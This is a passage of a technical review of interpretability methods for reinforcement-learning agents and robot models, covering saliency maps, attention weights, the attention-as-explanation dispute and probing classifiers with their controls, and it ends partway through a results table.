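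The agent earned a different amount of reward in every version, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its level in the normal game. So the map correctly marked the score as important, but it couldn't show how the score mattered or which changes would do most harm. The paper says that all but one of the object-masking correlations were statistically insignificant, but its results table shows the opposite, with p-values below 0.001 for every change except the fixed score. Even so, these correlations are weak evidence for the maps, because the largest, 0.27, accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

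The third claim was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies, which let it avoid them. If so, enemies should be more salient when they are closer to the agent, and saliency should correlate negatively with distance. The researchers measured this correlation over 1,000 frames of normal play and again after they moved the enemies.

| Enemy | Object masking: normal play | Object masking: enemy moved | Blur: normal play | Blur: enemy moved |
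|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The researchers conclude that saliency has little or nothing to do with distance. Their blur maps show a weak relationship between the two for all five enemies in normal play, but it almost disappears when the experimenter moves the enemies. The relationship may come from something else that changes with distance, such as the player's position on the board. As with the tunnel, the experiment tested the maps and not the behaviour, so the agent may well avoid enemies even if its saliency doesn't reflect how close they are.

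These tests covered only three claims about two games, on one kind of agent, so they don't show that saliency maps are usually wrong. But they show that a plausible reading of a map can fail when tested, which makes the 43 untested claims hard to rely on.

### Adding up saliency by object

Beylier and colleagues respond to these problems by calculating a total for each labelled object over a fixed set of 50 frames. For each frame, they

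- pass relevance from the output back to the last hidden layer and keep the units that together hold 90% of it,
- pass relevance from each of those units back to the pixels and add up what lands on the object, and
- multiply each unit's total by that unit's relevance to the output, and add the results.

They then average over the frames. If one unit has relevance 0.6 and sends half of it to the ball, and another has relevance 0.3 and sends a fifth, the ball's total for that frame is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. Because the frames stay the same throughout training, any change in these totals must come from changes in the network's weights.

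The first of their three case studies includes the Breakout agents that failed when the bricks changed colour. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which cover a similar number of pixels, and no agent's performance changed measurably. To find out why agents relied so heavily on the bricks, they varied the size of the buffer in which DQN and QR-DQN store past experience to learn from repeatedly. A2C and PPO have no such buffer. With larger buffers, the share of saliency on the bricks rose from about 25% to 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. The buffer experiment is more informative than a comparison of different algorithms because it changed only one setting, but the researchers trained only three agents for each buffer size.

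For the second case study, the researchers built a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, the second ball carried no reward. In another, the agent also gained a point for hitting it and lost one for missing it. Agents in the first variant had more saliency on the original ball, and agents in the second had more on the added ball. The researchers then gave 20 trained agents from each variant 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. As predicted from the saliency maps, the agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this preference. Agents in the first variant still went for the unrewarded ball some of the time, as expected from the remaining saliency on it.

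In the third case study, a simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press one of four buttons, and the colour of a screen indicated which one. The agent received a picture and information about its joints and muscles. Its saliency was mostly on the body information, perhaps because the buttons never moved and it could learn where to reach. When the researchers trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm, saliency on the buttons rose (p = 0.009, with ten agents in each group). Gradient maps also showed a rise, but it wasn't statistically conclusive. The new agents performed far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they had to look at. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the original agents and see whether they reach for the old positions.

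Adding up saliency by object doesn't remove the flaws of the underlying map. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, the larger ball received much more saliency even before training began. They prefer relevance propagation partly because it puts most of the relevance on objects, while the other methods they tried put over 60% on the background. But a map can concentrate on objects and still be wrong, as the edge detector shows, and Huber and colleagues note that some methods related to relevance propagation have failed the randomisation check. Beylier and colleagues partly address these concerns by repeating their main Atari and Pong results with three other kinds of map. The overall patterns remained, though the amounts for individual objects changed. Per-object totals also can't show relations, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle.

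### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

A map can also suggest a change to the network. In one experiment on CoinRun, the platform game with a coin at the end of each level, researchers computed saliency for the features in a middle layer instead of pixels. They used integrated gradients, which add up the gradient in small steps from a blank starting point to the actual activations. They labeled each feature by looking at the parts of the screen that activated it most. One feature seemed to respond to buzzsaws, and another to enemies moving left.

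If these labels were right, removing a feature should make the agent worse at avoiding the hazard named in the feature's label. The researchers edited the weights of the next layer so that the feature had no effect on it, and ran each agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed because of each hazard.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
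|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The specific failures are strong evidence that the agent uses these features to avoid these hazards. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the smaller rise in the last column. Removing the buzzsaw feature caused only about 39% as many extra buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible, so the agent must also detect buzzsaws in other ways, which the map missed.

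The approach worked because the researchers could find features to label, which depended on training the agents on varied levels. On average, two of the researchers judged 84% of features interpretable in agents trained on 100,000 levels, but only 20% in agents trained on 100. Their judgements differed widely, and they could sometimes guess which kind of agent they were looking at.

### Comparing agents with people

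Human gaze is a possible standard for judging an agent's map when nobody knows what the map should look like. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* compares blur maps of PPO agents with the gaze of expert players in six Atari games. The players had played almost frame by frame, which gave them time to look and think. The researchers also trained a separate network to predict human gaze, so they could compare the two on frames that only the agents had reached.

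The correlation between the agents' maps and human gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after. During training, similarity to human gaze rose and fell with the game score, with an average correlation of 0.81. This doesn't show that attending to the same things as people caused the higher scores, because two things that both improve with training will correlate even if neither affects the other. A comparison across other algorithms gave a weaker correlation of 0.63.

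The researchers also used human gaze to diagnose the agents' mistakes, by collecting frames from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' saliency maps resembled human gaze less than usual in these frames, which the researchers interpret as a failure to notice what mattered. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps resembled human gaze more than usual, so the researchers conclude that the agents perceived the danger but chose badly. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a bright patch on a ghost shows only that blurring the ghost changes the agent's output. The agent may not represent the ghost as a danger, or may be wrong about where it is heading.

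Differences from human gaze are just as hard to interpret. In Breakout, agents trained to weight distant rewards heavily had much of their saliency on the number of lives left, where people rarely look. This might be a distraction, or it might be how an agent without memory keeps track of a number that a person would remember. An agent can also play well using cues that people ignore. Human gaze is therefore useful for picking out frames to investigate, but agreement with it doesn't show that an agent uses an object as a person does.

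### From a map to a tested claim

The following steps combine the most useful parts of these studies.

1. Choose the frames in advance, and include enough of them that a few striking pictures can't decide the result. State whether the map concerns the policy or the value function, and how it scores a change.
2. Randomise the weights layer by layer and check that the pattern disappears. Repeat the analysis with another kind of map and with an untrained agent, and check whether large objects look important merely because of their size.
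3. Write the claim using the template, with a behaviour that someone could count. Name a rival explanation that predicts a different behaviour.
4. Change the state of the game so that the two explanations disagree. Make a control change of similar size to something that should be irrelevant.
5. Measure the behaviour as well as the saliency, in several separately trained agents. Decide beforehand what result would count against the claim.
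6. If the claim survives, edit the relevant feature inside the network and look for the specific error that the claim predicts.

In Breakout, one claim to test is that the agent aims at the tunnel wherever it is. The agent might instead have a habit of aiming left. Suppose it sends 60% of its shots to the left third of the wall when the tunnel is there. The experimenter moves the tunnel to the right third and, in a separate control, removes the same number of bricks from the right third without opening a tunnel. If 55% of shots go right with the tunnel there and only 20% in the control, the tunnel is guiding the agent's aim. If about 60% still go left in both cases, the agent is following a habit. If 55% go right in both cases, the agent is responding to missing bricks, whether or not they form a tunnel.

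## What attention weights show

An attention layer produces a map of weights every time the network runs, whereas researchers have to compute a saliency map separately. The weights are part of the calculation that leads to the action, but how much they reveal about what the agent looked at depends on how the network processes information before and after the attention layer.

### Agents that see only through attention

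In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, the part of the Atari agent that chooses actions receives information from each new frame only through attention. Convolutional layers and a memory layer turn the frame into a grid of 27 × 20 cells, each with a key and a value that include a code for its position. Four attention heads each apply a query to this grid. A second memory, which also drives the choice of action, produces the queries using only its state from the previous step. Each head returns a single vector, the weighted sum of the values of all 540 cells.

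With this bottleneck, the agent's median score across the Atari games was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for a convolutional network without attention.

The bottleneck makes low weights informative. If a cell has a weight near zero in all four heads, almost none of its content gets through, because it has no other path. The developers checked this by setting every weight below a tenth of the head's largest weight to zero and rescaling the rest. The agent's scores in four games did not get worse, so it doesn't need the cells with low weights.

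High weights are weaker evidence. They show that a cell's content reaches the next part of the network, but that part may not use it, as with the ball in the invented Pong-like game. So the developers also tested behaviour. In Seaquest, they pasted a fish into the left of the picture at the start of an episode, a point at which no fish had ever appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish wasn't part of the game, so the agent turned back and fired again. The next part of the network receives the picture only through attention, so information about the fish must have passed through it. The same reaction in an ordinary network would not support that conclusion.

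The developers compared attention with blur-based saliency maps on a frame from Ms. Pac-Man. They measured changes in the action probabilities, so a blur that raised all the logits equally would not count as a change. Policy saliency was concentrated around Pac-Man and matched one attention head. Value-function saliency matched another head, which followed paths further ahead. This suggests that the heads have different roles, but the developers judged the match by eye and report no measurement of it over many frames.

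Some of their other interpretations go beyond what the attention maps show. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, attention runs along the corridors leading away from the player, which they describe as scanning possible future paths and choosing safe ones. The maps show that the agent reads those cells, but not that it evaluates future paths, because an agent that simply turns away from any corridor with a ghost in it would also have to read them.

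### How mixing hides the source

Even in this agent, a cell can contain information from outside its own patch of the screen. By a rough calculation from the layer sizes, each cell draws on 20 × 20 pixels after the convolutional layers and 36 × 36 once the first memory layer has combined it with its neighbours. That memory also passes information between neighbouring cells at every step, so after ten steps a cell could contain information from 80 pixels away, half the width of the screen. The agent may use little of this distant information, but the attention map doesn't show how much it uses.

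The problem is worse in a network with several attention layers. Suppose that after the first layer, the information in the ball's cell is 90% from the ball and 10% from the floor, and the information in a floor cell is 60% from the ball and 40% from the floor. The second layer then gives the ball's cell a weight of 0.2 and the floor cell 0.8. A map of the second layer makes the floor look four times as important as the ball, but 66% of the information in the output comes from the ball (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66).

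Many networks also add each cell's previous content to the attention layer's output, and the weights don't reflect this addition. The Box-World attention pictures came from inside a deeper network, so they can't show that the agent ignored part of its input, as weights at a bottleneck can.

### The dispute over text classifiers

In 2019, researchers who study language disagreed over whether attention weights explain a network's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Their main network reads the text in both directions before the attention layer, so the vector for each word may already contain information about all the others. They reasoned that if the weights explain the output, words with large weights should also matter by other measures, and very different weights should produce a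 different output.

To test the first prediction, they ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average τ for one class in each task.

| Task | Network that mixes words before attention | Network that keeps words separate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 0.37 | 0.65 |
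| Hockey or baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| World or business news | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Agreement is much better when the words stay separate, as we would expect if mixing is the main problem. Removing one word at a time gave similarly weak correlations for the main network.

To test the second prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights. They also searched for the most different weights for each text that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. In some cases, changing the weights did change the output. This happened when the network identified diabetes from a patient's hospital record, probably because a few words in the record were enough to identify it.

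Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but not the search for alternative weights. The original network computes its weights with one learned rule, whereas Jain and Wallace imposed new weights by hand for each text. A film review has 179 words on average and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights will inevitably give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests:

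- Train the network with equal weights on all words. On film reviews, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.902 to 0.879, but on news it hardly changed, from 0.964 to 0.960. If a network does as well with equal weights, its attention weights can't explain much.
- Train the network from eight different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Give the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the original network's weights.
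- Train a second network to give the same outputs as the first with different weights. This was possible, but the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. They were also poor guides for the simpler network, which scored only 0.700 with them on film reviews.

The third test is good evidence that the original weights contain information about which words matter, but the fourth confirms that a network can reach nearly the same outputs with quite different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether we want a plausible explanation or a faithful one, which describes how the network actually reached its output.

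Later reviews haven't reversed this. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) covers both papers and advises extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) repeats Jain and Wallace's negative answers to both questions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases where a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it failed. Where the model's tendency to use the word was strongest, the word's mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These are averages over all heads, so individual heads might still differ, but the overall weights don't show whether the model will obey.

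Both sides of the 2019 dispute thus agree that a map of attention weights is not by itself a faithful explanation, which is the most important point for judging claims about agents. Whether the weights matter at all has to be tested for each network. The developers of the Atari agent ran a test similar to the equal-weights test by training a version whose queries were the same at every step. Over seven games, the median score fell from 541% of the human level to 275%. Being able to change its queries evidently helps the agent in most of these games. The exception was Seaquest, the game with the pasted fish, where the agent did better with fixed queries.

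### A robot that attends to the right object

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared attention with behaviour in six vision-language-action models, which are networks that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In the main tests, the arm had to pick up a grocery item, such as a tin of soup, and put it in a basket in a simulated scene.

During training, each item had a usual place. The researchers swapped the requested item with another, kept the instruction the same, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six models closed it at the requested item's usual place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the item itself. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the usual place in 121 of 200 episodes and on the requested item in 42.

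An arm that returns to an item's training location might be responding to the familiar scene or to the instruction. To test this, the researchers kept the scene as it was in training but asked for a different item. Three of the models still moved the arm mainly to the original item's location. The other three, including π0.5, usually moved it to where the newly requested item had been in its own training scenes. In these three models, the instruction affects the movement, but mostly by selecting a location learned in training.

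By contrast, the attention map of π0.5 alone would lead one to expect the arm to go to the right place. Zhang and colleagues measured the attention from the item's name in the instruction to each patch of the camera image. After they moved the item, the patches showing it received 6.4 times the average weight. When the instruction named another item in the scene, the same patches received only 1.3 times the average, so the attention was specific to the name. In the four other models they measured this way, the weight on the item's patches stayed between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

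### Cutting the two routes

In π0.5, the instruction can influence the arm by two routes. In the image route, the units that represent the image attend to the instruction, and the units that produce the movement then attend to those image units. In the direct route, the movement units attend to the instruction. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer and head, without changing the image or the instruction.

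They also made a stricter count, which left out reaches in two of the five tasks but kept those tasks' episodes in the total of 200. In those two tasks, the swap had put the requested item where other items stood during training, so the arm might have gone there only because it had done so in training.

| Blocked in π0.5 | Reaches of the moved item | Closes at the old place | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
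| Nothing | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both routes | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(Completed tasks can exceed reaches because they include the two tasks with uncounted reaches.)

Blocking the image route reduced the 29 reaches to zero, so π0.5 does use the item's location to guide the arm. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the reaches and nearly halved the closes at the old place, so that route usually pulls the arm away from the item. Blocking both routes eliminated the extra reaches, so they depended on the image route, which the direct route often overrides.

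General damage to the network could explain a fall to zero, but probably not a rise from 29 to 64. The arm also still worked in the original scenes, reaching the item in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked and in 213 of 250 with the image route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so a test on familiar layouts would never reveal the conflict.

A further experiment tested what the direct route carries by giving the image units the normal instruction to fetch the orange juice and the movement units an instruction for another item. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper closed where that other item had been during training. It never did so when the movement units received the normal instruction or none. We would expect this error if the direct route connects an instruction to a remembered place.

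The movement units' attention to the moved item reflected only one of the two changes in reaching. Blocking the image route reduced this attention to 0.54 times its normal level in the median episode. Blocking the direct route left it almost unchanged, at 1.04 times normal, even though the arm reached the item more than twice as often.

With both routes blocked, no instruction reached the movement units, but the gripper still closed at the old place 86 times, so the scene itself must also guide the arm there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two routes aren't completely separate, because the units that represent the instruction already carry information from the image.

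The researchers then used the two effects to correct the robot. If v is the movement the network would normally produce, v_g the part due to the image route and v_d the part due to the direct route, the corrected movement is

v + 5v_g − v_d

Over all ten grocery tasks, this correction raised the share of episodes in which the arm reached the moved item from 22.0% to 52.6%, now counting every reach. It didn't help with the barbecue sauce, whose name drew no more attention to the sauce than other items' names did. In π0, an earlier model whose attention doesn't follow moved items, the correction produced only 6 reaches in 500 episodes. The attention weights were thus useful for judging where this correction could work, even though they were a poor guide to what the robot would do.

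### Demonstrations, rewards and unused instructions

π0.5 learned these tasks by imitating demonstrations, so the study tells us more about how to test an attention claim than about what training by reward produces. Reward would not necessarily remove the shortcut. If every item stays in its usual place, both routes earn the same reward, and only training with moved items would favour the image route. Researchers could run the same cuts before and after tuning a robot by reward, to see whether the tuning strengthens the image route or weakens the direct one.

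Other studies also find that robots trained on demonstrations often make little use of their instructions. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained without instructions with one that received them.

| Tasks | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
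| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

LIBERO Goal uses the same scene for several tasks, so the robot needs the instruction to know which one to do. In the other sets, the scene alone is nearly enough to identify the task, so a high score on those sets is no evidence that a robot uses its instructions, whatever its attention map looks like.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, looked at how such a shortcut develops from layer to layer. They trained robots on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then switched the angles. To see which cue was winning, they compared the network's internal state h with its typical states for the instructed task and for the task that usually went with the camera angle:

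m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

For example, if h is 6 units from the state for the instructed task and 2 from the other, and those two states are 8 apart, m is 0.5. A positive value means that the camera angle has more influence than the instruction. The researchers then blocked the movement units' attention to the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. In all three models they examined this way, the image pushed the state towards the shortcut in early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction largely corrected this in later layers, but in the models more prone to the shortcut, the instruction corrected it only weakly or pushed the state further towards the shortcut. An attention map from a single layer could therefore mislead readers about which input has more influence in the end.

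Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions given to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and traced the effects through the models' layers. Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had a large effect, but naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect. They used LIBERO's long tasks, in which Lian and colleagues' model did well without any instructions, so the scene may have shown the models what to do despite the wrong name. Wulff and Cangelosi measured error against the original demonstration, so their results show that the words influence the movement but not that the robots interpret them correctly.

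### Moving the object and blocking the link

To test a claim that an agent attends to an object and acts on it, a researcher should first move the object and check whether both the attention and the behaviour follow. If only the attention follows, as it usually did in π0.5, the attention map is a misleading guide to what the agent will do. The researcher should then block attention to the object and check whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

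As in the test suggested for Box-World, the researcher should then block random links for comparison, choosing links that add up to about the same weight as the blocked one. If the object has a weight of 0.60, blocking it makes all the other weights grow by a factor of 2.5, which might disrupt the agent whatever the object is. Blocking a random link with a weight of 0.01 makes the others grow by only 1%, so it is hardly a fair comparison. Zhang and colleagues didn't cut random links, although the arm's success in familiar scenes provides some of the same reassurance.

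The Atari agent's developers report that in Breakout it places a patch of attention on the ball's path, like a trip wire, and moves the paddle once the ball crosses it. A researcher could test this by redirecting the ball in mid-flight. Suppose the patch moves to the new path and the paddle responds in 94% of trials. Suppose also that the paddle responds in 35% of trials when the researcher blocks the patch, and in 92% when the researcher instead blocks randomly chosen cells with the same total attention weight. These results would support the developers' account. If blocking the random cells also reduced the response to about 35%, the agent would simply be sensitive to any large change in its attention weights.

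## Probing for information about objects

Researchers test whether an agent's activations contain a particular fact, such as where the key is, by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the activations. A map of attention weights shows only which cells a layer reads, not what information the activations contain as a result.

### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose we want to know whether an agent keeps track of a ball that has rolled behind a wall. The procedure is as follows.

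1. Define the fact so that a program can label it, here "the ball is behind the wall", yes or no.
2. Freeze the agent's weights, let it play, and record one layer's activations at each step. Take the label for that step from the game's own state.
3. Split the recordings by whole episodes. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a probe could score well on frames from its training episodes just by recognising them. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained on 70% of episodes and tested on the rest.
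4. Train a linear classifier on the first set and score it on the second.
5. Repeat this for other layers and for several separately trained agents.

For a yes-or-no fact, the probe computes

p = σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here z is the list of activations, and training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. With activations (2, 1), weights (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the sum is 1.5 and the probe gives a probability of 0.82 that the ball is behind the wall. For a fact with several possible values, the probe has a set of weights for each value and applies a softmax.

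Accuracy is a poor score when one answer is much more common. Say the ball is hidden in 50 of 1,000 test frames.

| | Always answers "not hidden" | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden balls found | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms | 0 of 950 | 40 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| F1 for "hidden" | 0 | 0.62 |
| F1 for "not hidden" | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

The F1 score for a class is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Bush and colleagues used it for Sokoban because the agent never steps on most squares again, and a probe could be right about most of them by always predicting "never".

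For a quantity such as the ball's height, the usual score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value, ĉ the probe's estimate and c̄ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. A negative score is worse than that.

### How a probe can work out the answer itself

A probe's high score may come from what the probe learned rather than what the agent represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, a large network trained on the activations might learn to detect a ball itself.

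The problem is especially serious for relations between objects. Suppose one unit, a, is 1 when the ball is in the left half of the screen and 0 otherwise, and another, b, does the same for the paddle. We want to know whether the network represents that the two are on the same side. No linear probe can compute this from a and b, because its scores for the two "same side" cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1), always have the same sum as its scores for the two "different side" cases. But a probe with two hidden units can compute h₁ = a + b and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), then output 1 − h₁ + 2h₂, which is 1 when the sides match and 0 when they don't. This probe is always right, even if the agent never compares the two positions.

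The same doubt arises about a language model that navigates grid worlds in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 39.1% of cells, and probes with a hidden layer about 70%. The study suggests that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but the larger probes may also have computed some of this information themselves. Even the larger probes recovered only a rough map. They found the goal in 83–99% of cases, partly by labelling several neighbouring cells as the goal, and they recovered walls poorly.

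Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task with random labels. They probed ELMo, a language network, for each word's part of speech. In the control task, every distinct word received a random part of speech and kept it throughout, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
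|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and could memorise almost anything. Shrinking its hidden layer barely reduced its accuracy. The smaller Sokoban probes had only 160 weights, 32 for each of five possible answers, so they had little capacity to memorise.

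Selectivity has its critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks nothing like language, since "love" must always be a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the study's other tests pointed the opposite way. A probe can learn random labels for words easily if the network encodes which word it is reading, and that is a fact about the network. I would therefore treat low selectivity as a reason for doubt about the probe, and not as proof that the information is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reads it in much the same way. (The word also has other meanings in this literature, so it is worth checking the formula.)

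With a game-playing agent, the experimenter has to decide what the random labels should attach to, and one good choice is the time step. An agent usually picks up the key partway through a level, so a probe for "holding the key" could do well by reading only how long the level has lasted. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. In a game, the experimenter could shuffle the labels among frames from the same time step. If a probe does much better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it must be reading more than the elapsed time.

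### Comparing with the pixels and an untrained network

Two further controls keep the labels and change what the probe reads. A probe on the raw observation shows whether the fact was already easy to read from the input. A probe on an untrained network shows whether any network of the same design would make the fact readable. Even random layers can do this, because they give the probe many new combinations of the input to choose from. Both controls test how easily the fact can be extracted. As McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a layer can't add information about the input, but it can make that information easier to extract.

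In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) ran all these controls on IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to predict the next frames of a game. The table gives r² for linear probes in Breakout.

| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| Network with random weights | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Activations with shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 |
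| IRIS, best layer | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND, best layer | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect paddle scores are not evidence of what the networks learned, because a probe on the pixels does equally well. The ball scores are more informative, although the controls probably exaggerate the gap. The ball is visible in the pixels, so a control score of −1.31 suggests that the probe overfitted its training frames. In IRIS, the horizontal score was already 0.83 at the stage that compresses each picture, and the layers that predict the future added only 0.02.

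Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probe's direction and found that larger pushes changed the predictions more. That is weak evidence that the network uses the ball's position, because a large push in almost any direction would change the predictions, and the test didn't check whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Some of the most thorough probing of reward-trained systems was done on AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible moves, and McGrath and colleagues probed only the network, at many points in training and at each of its 20 main layers. Their labels came from programs that compute chess concepts, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate. For every concept, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty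 that made it rely on few of the layer's 16,384 activations. The positions stayed the same throughout, so any rise in the score came from a change in the network.

Many concepts became much easier to read after about 32,000 of the million training steps. By 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth layer could predict the overall evaluation by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, with an r² above 0.75. The network's choice of opening moves also changed rapidly in this period. This is consistent with the new information affecting play, but McGrath and colleagues say their probes measure only correlation.

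The probe's most extreme errors included 12 positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish's static evaluation did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's static evaluation doesn't need to account for such captures because its search can handle them, but AlphaZero's network seems to have taken them into account.

Probe results also depend on the layer. In AlphaZero, a probe for an opponent's mating threat improved all the way through the network, whereas results for material imbalance peaked early and then fell. A researcher who probed only the last layer might have concluded that AlphaZero barely represented material imbalance.

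### Hex, where researchers also tested play

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) also asked whether an AlphaZero agent acts on such concepts. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A "bridge" is a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other and still connect the pieces.

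The researchers trained probes on 2,500 boards per concept, with and without the pattern. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board by the same random rule, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. This is a good control because the network has no built-in notion of neighbouring cells, so only training can make a concept easier for a probe to detect on the real boards than on the rearranged ones.

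They also built 100 boards for each concept to test the agent's play. On a bridge board, the opponent attacks the bridge, and the agent wins only if it replies correctly.

| | Patterns that help a player connect, such as bridges | "Dead" cells, which can't affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Probes at the end of training | High selectivity for most | Lower selectivity |
| Play at the end of training | Uses all of them to win | Still fills a dead cell in 25% of tests |

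Here the probes and the play broadly agree. The agent may waste moves on dead cells because doing so does it no harm once the result is settled. Surprisingly, play began to improve before the probes did, probably because the search found the winning replies by trying moves out, and training then taught the network to imitate the search. An agent can therefore pass a behavioural test for a concept before its network represents that concept in a form that a probe can detect. Lovering and colleagues didn't show that errors in the representation cause errors in play.

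### Facts that are no longer on the screen

Probes are particularly useful for hidden objects, because a probe on the current image should fail to find them. Voudouris and colleagues found no robust evidence of object permanence in the behaviour of their PPO and Dreamer agents. A probe on such an agent's activations could show whether it had lost track of the hidden object or had kept the information without acting on it.

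Probing for object identity needs a similar design. The experimenter could have the agent push one of two identical boxes, let the boxes swap places, and train a probe to predict which one the agent had pushed. The boxes should stay in place in half the episodes, or the probe could succeed by using only the pushed box's original position.

Agents can remember past information. *ALER* (2026) tests an agent with a memory on a task with a series of cues. Probes predict the previous cue from the agent's recurrent state with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 0.99. The experimenters trained a separate probe for each value of the current cue, so the probes couldn't use the current cue to predict the previous one.

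Allchin used much simpler tasks in which the hidden fact is known exactly. In one, a string of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time, and the agent chooses about half of the symbols. It earns a reward if the final number of 1s is even, so it should remember whether the number of 1s so far is even. Allchin generated 153 random tasks of this kind, checked that the network could hold the hidden state when trained directly to do so, and then trained agents using only reward.

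| Result | Number of tasks |
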